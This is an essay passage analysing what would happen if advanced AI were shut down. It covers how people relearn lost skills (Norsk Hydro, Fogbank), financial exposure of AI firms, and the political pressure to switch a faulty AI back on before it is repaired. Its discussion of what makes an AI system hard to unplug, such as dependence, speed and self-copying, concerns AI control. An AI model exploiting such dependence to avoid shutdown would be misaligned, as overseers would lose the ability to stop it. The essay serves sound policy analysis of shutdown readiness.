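On 19 March 2019 ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into parts for cars and buildings was hit hardest. It produced about half its normal output in the first days and 70% to 80% after a week, although its building systems unit had almost stopped.

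The BBC reported that in some cases long-retired workers came back to help colleagues run production lines the old way, and that many other lines had to stop. Hydro does not seem to have published how many retired workers returned or how much of the output depended on them. Its current staff did most of the manual work while technicians restored computers from backups. The retired workers evidently helped, but there is no good evidence that the company would have failed without them.

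Still, retired workers could be very useful after an AI shutdown. Jackson had to borrow its water operators, but most towns have retired operators of their own and could call on them at the same time. A utility could prepare cheaply by keeping a list of their telephone numbers and inviting them to its drills. But the list would become less useful every year, and would last perhaps fifteen or twenty years after AI took over the work.

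### The enrichment paradox

If all the experts have gone, recovery may be much slower. *The enrichment paradox*, the model by Park, Kim and Han (2026) that predicts centuries of recovery, assumes that people learn faster the more they already know. Once the AI is off, skill grows at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)

Here H is skill as a share of full mastery, α is the speed of learning, and ε is a small allowance for education and training, without which people with no skill would never learn. With the model's values, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, people with no skill improve by 0.0005 per unit of time, and people with half of full mastery improve about 25 times as fast.

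Park and colleagues say that it takes about 2,000 units of time to get from nothing to half of full skill. Their own equation gives a much shorter time:

time = ln[(0.51/0.5)/0.01] / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units

The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), the time people would need to reach full skill if they kept learning at their first-day rate. But in the model's equation, they learn faster as they go. Elsewhere, the paper reports 78 time units, which matches a start from 1% skill, and 28 when ε is 0.25.

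The paper does not define the time unit for recovery. If the unit is a week, 92 units is less than two years. But the simulations replace 2% of the population in each unit, which would suit something closer to a year, and recovery would then take most of a century. With the error taken into account, the result is less extreme but still serious.

Whether beginners learn as slowly as the model assumes matters more. The medical students in the microsurgery course had no surgical experience, and in eight hours they nearly halved the time they needed. Two thirds of the original class learned from videos alone and did about as well in the first test as those taught by surgeons, though they had forgotten more a year later. Beginners can clearly gain some skill quickly because somebody else has it, or had it when the video was made.

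For a whole society, then, the number of people who can teach a skill matters most. Suppose ten people in a country can still run a certain kind of plant by hand, and in each six-week round, everyone who has the skill trains four others. After four rounds, or 24 weeks, the country has 6,250 operators. This growth starts slowly when few people have the skill, as the model assumes, but it soon speeds up. If the job required as much experience as that of Jackson's most senior operators, each round would take three years, and the same growth would take twelve years.

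Manuals are a much less reliable substitute for people. In the 2000s the US government needed to make more of a secret material code-named Fogbank to refurbish nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s, and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers needed years and tens of millions of dollars to make it again. They discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity. The original workers hadn't known it was important, so even perfect notes would have left it out.

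Making Fogbank, a material used in US nuclear warheads, is a fair example of a skill that was almost entirely lost and then recovered. The people who recovered it had money, scientists and time. A waterworks whose AI was switched off might have the money and scientists, but it wouldn't have the time.

In the model, working without AI one day in five would prevent some of the loss, leaving people with 31% of their full skill instead of 16%, a relative gain of 92%. Two AI-free days in five would leave them with 53%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the model's main predictions, including the slow recovery, so these figures are better read as an argument for regular practice than as a timetable.

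### When the old way is no longer enough

Even if people regained all their old skills, they might be unable to run a system that has since grown around machines. Telephone operators, for example, once connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard, and a quick one could handle roughly 200 simple local calls an hour. A large city whose residents make two million calls in the busiest hour would need 10,000 operators working at once, so the few people who remember the job could not carry that traffic however much they practiced.

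But a city could keep its people alive with fewer than two million calls an hour. Americans make about 240 million emergency calls a year, or roughly 27,000 an hour. If each operator connected 200 calls an hour, fewer than 140 operators at a time could in principle connect them all, although spreading them around the country and covering busy periods would take many more. People could provide this minimum service if they had the equipment, but phone companies scrapped the switchboards long ago.

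Some aircraft are impossible for people to fly unaided, which is an example of the fourth result. In the 1980s NASA tested the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. It was so unstable that a small pitching movement doubled in roughly 0.15 seconds, less time than a pilot needs to react. If uncorrected, the movement would have grown about a hundredfold within a second. Computers corrected it 40 times a second, and if they had all failed, the aircraft would have broken up however good the pilot was.

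Nobody has to fly an X-29, though. An airline that could no longer fly an aircraft of this kind could use an older one, or passengers could stay at home. People's inability to perform a function threatens their survival only if they cannot do without it and have no cruder way of providing it.

Synthetic fertiliser meets that description better than any aircraft. In 1900, farmers relied mostly on manure, crop rotation and natural deposits for nitrogen, and they fed about 1.6 billion people. Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser was feeding nearly half of humanity. If the fertiliser factories disappeared, relearning the methods of 1900 would not let farmers feed today's eight billion people on their present diets, though eating less meat would close much of the gap. *Erewhon* makes the same argument about steam power, that the population has grown to a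 size that depends on it.

An AI shutdown would leave fertiliser factories intact, and chemists ran them for a century without advanced AI. The risk is that people could come to depend on AI as they do on fertiliser. Billions of people came to depend on a chemical process over decades, without anyone deciding that they should.

### What AI has changed so far

There is no public evidence that AI has yet changed power, water, food supply or urgent medical care in this way anywhere. Older automation has changed the power grid and the telephone network, but that automation would keep working if a government stopped only advanced AI. If the government shut down data centres in general, it would have to exempt those of the phone companies, or utilities might lose the telephones they need to run their systems by hand.

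Highly automated warehouses like Ocado's are the closest to a case where people couldn't do the work without AI, but if one stopped, most customers could still go to an ordinary shop. AI may also free up extra transmission capacity on the power grid, and if operators promised that capacity to new hospitals and housing, the grid could become a more serious case.

Software written by AI is a less visible problem. It would keep running after a shutdown, but when it broke, people would have to repair code that no person had read closely. Programmers can learn to read unfamiliar code, so repairs would be slow but possible. If the software controlled a water plant, though, the repair could take longer than the plant's buffer would last. The experiment by Shen and Tamkin suggests that programmers trained with AI would be worst at this kind of work.

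Utilities can prevent much of this by keeping their ordinary controllers connected. But a company might remove one to save on maintenance, or a town might build more homes than it can supply. Neither would look like a decision about AI safety, and the planning officer approving the homes would probably never hear about the controller.

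## Whether the collapse would be temporary

Premise 4 is that the fall in output would be temporary. The fall during the lockdowns was temporary because most firms reopened with the same staff and equipment. Recovery from a shutdown of all advanced AI would depend on what people could safely switch back on.

### Three endings

Developers might find the fault, repair it and restart the same AI. If they could not repair it, they might build a safer AI to replace it. If nobody ever built one that people trusted, people would have to work without advanced AI indefinitely.

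| Ending | Time without advanced AI | Relearning needed to survive | Relearning needed for full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same AI returns | Days to months | Only where people start below the minimum | Almost none |
| A safer AI replaces it | Perhaps years | Only where people start below the minimum | Some, to do the work in the meantime and then to use the new system |
| People work without advanced AI | Indefinitely | Only where people start below the minimum | A great deal, and output may still stay lower |

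How the collapse ends makes little difference to survival, because most stored supplies run out long before anyone knows how it will end. A town with four days of water has to restore a minimum supply within four days, whether the AI comes back next year or never. Where people can already provide the minimum without AI, as they probably can for power and water today, they could survive with little relearning however the collapse ends.

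Full recovery would take longer. In the earlier example, the crew reached the minimum in 12 days and its output before AI in 54, but it never matched the AI. A whole economy would have the same problem, although it could eventually make up the difference in other ways. If output settled a third below its level with AI and then grew by 2% a year, it would take about 20 years to return to that level.

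People could also accept the lower output. If AI had raised output by half, losing a third would return them to roughly what they produced before AI, which is far above starvation level. A lasting fall of this size would invalidate the comparison with lockdown, but it would not prove Kaczynski right.

Employers would have to choose between waiting and retraining before they knew whether the AI would be restored. Suppose a hospital needs a year to retrain staff, and the AI's developer promises a repair within six months. If the hospital waits and the repair fails, it has no retrained staff for 18 months. If it starts at once and the repair works, it has wasted six months of training. That waste is worth risking for stroke care, but a marketing agency could reasonably wait.

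### Lasting damage from a temporary shock

Even if the AI came back, output might not fully recover. Economists call a lasting loss from a temporary shock hysteresis. When trade collapses, some firms close, and their workers move to other jobs or stop looking for work. Customers may return a year later, after the team that served them has split up.

Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) point out in *Hysteresis and Business Cycles* that output in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade after the global financial crisis. A small lasting loss can eventually exceed a larger temporary one. Suppose a shutdown cuts output by 10% for two years, and output then stays 3% below what it would have been. The losses in the first two years amount to a fifth of a year's output, and those over the next 30 years amount to another nine tenths of a year's output.

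The frequency of such losses is less certain. Cerra and Saxena argue that all types of recession cause permanent losses. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, which quotes them, adds that hysteresis after 2007–2009 was much smaller than its author had feared, though well above zero. The quick recovery from the lockdowns, when furlough kept workers attached to their employers, suggests that governments can prevent much of this lasting damage.

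*Estimating Hysteresis Effects* finds that in the US, recessions caused by weak demand do lasting damage through long-term unemployment and people leaving the labour force, while output per worker hardly changes. An AI shutdown might do less damage of this kind, because employers would need more people. For example, an accounting firm might rehire the bookkeeper it had replaced with AI.

Lost know-how is the greater worry. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* found that aircraft production costs fit a model in which a firm's experience fades over time and only some of it carries over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. This model fit much better than economists' earlier assumption that a manufacturer's costs keep falling as it builds more of the same product. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* raises the possibility that a recession makes many firms lose experience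 at once, as production slows and institutional memory fades.

AI companies could lose expertise too. If a company had to stop work for three years, many of its engineers would leave, including some who understood the faulty system best. A long shutdown could therefore delay the safer AI that was supposed to end it.

### Restarting Fogbank

Restarting production can be slow, as it was for Fogbank, a secret material that American engineers had to relearn how to make. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, needed it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. Production had stopped years earlier, and little remained of the factory except a small pilot plant. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that the decision to restart came in 2000 and that NNSA did not recertify the process until 2008.

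GAO's audit *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) explains much of the delay. NNSA planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and spend two years perfecting the process, but the plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

The problems cost $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production and $23 million on developing an alternative material. The other $24 million, more than a third of the total, kept the plant that assembles the warheads on standby and maintained its technicians' skills while they waited for Fogbank.

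NNSA had considered an alternative to Fogbank in 2000, but dropped the idea partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Yet GAO notes that NNSA had warned, in its review of an earlier warhead programme, that having made something before often doesn't guarantee being able to make it again.

NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe, but concedes that the departure of experienced staff complicated the work, according to its answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). GAO also puts much of the blame on management. NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules, and the programme's manager had no authority over the plant's construction. The plant's late start matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly, so forgotten knowledge may explain less of the delay than the popular account suggests.

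Developers could restart the same AI much more easily, because they could load the stored weights onto the same chips. Fogbank is a better comparison for the manual work that AI had replaced. A company that had scrapped its old equipment and let its experienced staff go might remember that it once did the work by hand, but badly underestimate how long it would take to resume.

### The value of AI firms and their debt

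A shutdown would also destroy wealth, and the amount would depend on how long investors expected it to last. Suppose a data centre earns $1 billion a year from AI, and its chips have five useful years left. A two-week shutdown costs it about $38 million, less than 1% of its expected revenue. A two-year shutdown costs it $2 billion, or 40%, because the chips become outdated while they are off. If the AI never returns, the owner keeps only what the site and chips are worth for other purposes, but still has to repay the money it borrowed to pay for them.

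These debts are growing fast. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the technology companies with the largest data centres, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts hyperscalers' total obligations, including debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

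The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to others. The Bank does not model a shutdown. One of its concerns is that investors might lower their expectations of AI revenue, and a lasting shutdown would cause an extreme case of that.

The $4 trillion is not an estimate of what a shutdown would cost. If the government stopped only advanced AI, hyperscalers could pay some of the debts with income from advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services. If it closed all data centres, they would lose much of that income too.

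Shareholders would lose money as well. The Bank of England's *All chips in!*, a 2025 staff article, put AI stocks at roughly 44% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Halving the value of those stocks would lower the index by about 22%, even if no other stock fell.

In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value, and Morningstar's report says that the effects on other markets were limited. Prices soon recovered part of the loss, but they might not if the AI were gone for good. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, thinks a loss of public trust in AI could affect asset values until authorities and businesses dealt with its causes. A quick and convincing repair would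 therefore limit the financial damage.

None of this would stop a water pump directly, but a waterworks might need to borrow to hire operators and buy chemicals just as frightened banks stopped lending. A government could lend to it instead, although the Bank of England warns that rising public debt is leaving governments less able to respond to shocks. Money is still easier to replace than skill, because a finance ministry can guarantee a loan in an afternoon, while Jackson's most senior water operators needed years of experience.

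### The pressure to switch back on

As these losses mounted, more people would want the AI back, whether or not anyone had repaired it. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues in Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* that a shutdown could be reversed in the same way as OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to his return.

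Newman's explanation is that a shutdown harms particular people, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone. Senior OpenAI employees knew they stood to lose the millions of dollars they were about to make from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. The people a shutdown protects would be spared an unknown chance of an unknown disaster, and few of them would campaign for that. Newman also expects decision-makers to delay until it is almost too late, then act hastily and badly. He compares the effect of stopping an AI deeply integrated into the world economy to that of shutting off the internet.

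Altman's dismissal did not interrupt ChatGPT or leave anyone without an essential service, and the board still had to give way. On that reasoning, a government that had cut off hospitals' AI would come under far more pressure. But a government has powers that a company's board lacks, and an AI company's staff could not undo a shutdown order by threatening to join a competitor under the same order.

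Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, considered the problem after British Foreign Office officials asked whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut names dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to unplug; others include speed and the ability to copy itself. People lose more by unplugging a system they depend on, but Sourbut thinks it may matter more that each thing lost is valuable to somebody, who then has a reason to resist. People may be unable to unplug the AI because they don't agree to do it, and agreement is harder when the danger is more ambiguous. Sourbut expects emotional attachment to AI companions to add perhaps as much pressure against unplugging as economic dependence does.

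The pressure to switch the AI back on would probably increase as savings and benefits ran out and the danger seemed to recede because the AI was off. Developers who stood to lose billions might convince themselves that a repair was ready. A shutdown meant to last until the AI was safe could then end with the same AI running again with the same fault.

Relearning could therefore be worthwhile even for people who would survive without it. When staff can run a service by hand, fewer people demand the AI back, and developers have more time to test a repair. Sourbut similarly recommends avoiding dependence on unproven systems and planning how to relieve the harm of a shutdown.

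### When people can see the danger

A reader of Newman's essay objected that it drew the wrong lesson. The reader argued that people supported the board while they assumed Altman had done something bad, and stopped when they concluded that it had no real reason to dismiss him. The reader therefore thought a shutdown would hold if there were a real reason for it. Newman partly agrees, since he counts the lack of a compelling explanation among the board's mistakes.

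Japan's experience with nuclear power supports the objection. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, reactors produced more than a quarter of the country's electricity. That summer the government ordered large users in the Tokyo and Tohoku regions to cut their peak demand by 15%, and many households saved power voluntarily. By May 2012 no reactor was running. Japan restarted two that summer but ran none between September 2013 and August 2015. By the end of 2025 it had restarted only 14 of the 54 reactors it had before the accident.

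People had seen reactor buildings explode on television, so nobody had to persuade them that the danger was real. Japan could also maintain its electricity supply by burning more imported gas, coal and oil, though this was expensive. The case shows that a country can keep a major technology switched off for years after a visible disaster, provided it has another way to deliver the essential service.

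An AI shutdown might follow a test result that experts interpreted differently, before any disaster had happened. That would be closer to the situation Newman describes. He proposes letting an independent body decide, using clear criteria set in advance, like the safety officer who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. He also proposes rehearsing the shutdown and keeping advanced AI out of critical systems. Clear criteria would help the public understand why the AI was off, but people still would not be able to see the danger themselves.

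### Countries with less money

Poorer countries would find it harder to wait for a recovery. In 2020 the US could borrow trillions of dollars cheaply to support households and firms. Many poorer governments could borrow much less, and at higher interest rates. If a shutdown caused a deep recession in rich countries, poorer ones would also lose export earnings and the money that migrants send home.

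Some places would lose less at first because they use less AI in essential functions. But AI may also provide services that a place never had before. Suppose a rural clinic uses AI to read chest X-rays, and the nearest radiologist is a day's drive away. After a shutdown, the staff could not go back to reading X-rays themselves, because none of them ever did. They would need a radiologist to teach them or to read the images remotely.

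A few countries might even gain work. Nearly two million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced office services, doing the kinds of tasks that AI can take over. Foreign companies that lost their AI might need more of these workers, if they could still afford them.

Rich countries could reduce the harm. Giving 500 million people a dollar a day would cost about $180 billion a year, less than half a per cent of rich countries' combined output. But help also has to reach people quickly, and food has to be available where they are, as migrant workers found during India's lockdown.

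### Countries that keep their AI running

If some countries kept their AI on, the others might recover faster by importing goods they could no longer make efficiently. Germany benefited from such imports when it lost Russian gas. A country without AI could import medicines or spare parts, but not most of its water or emergency care.

Its exporters would have to compete with foreign firms that still used AI, and some would close or move abroad. A temporary shutdown could also cause a lasting loss if customers who changed supplier didn't return afterwards. Governments might fear falling behind militarily. Some people would connect to foreign AI, as Italian programmers could when Italy blocked ChatGPT.

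A country that stopped alone would also remove less of the danger. In the earlier example based on Jones's method, a shutdown was worth $100,000 per person and cost $34,000 in lost output. If a country's own AI accounts for only 30% of the extinction risk, and the rest comes from systems abroad that keep running, its shutdown is worth only $30,000 per person to its citizens. That is less than the $34,000 cost, even if nobody dies for lack of an essential service. If other countries agreed to stop too, the shutdown would again be worth far more than it cost.
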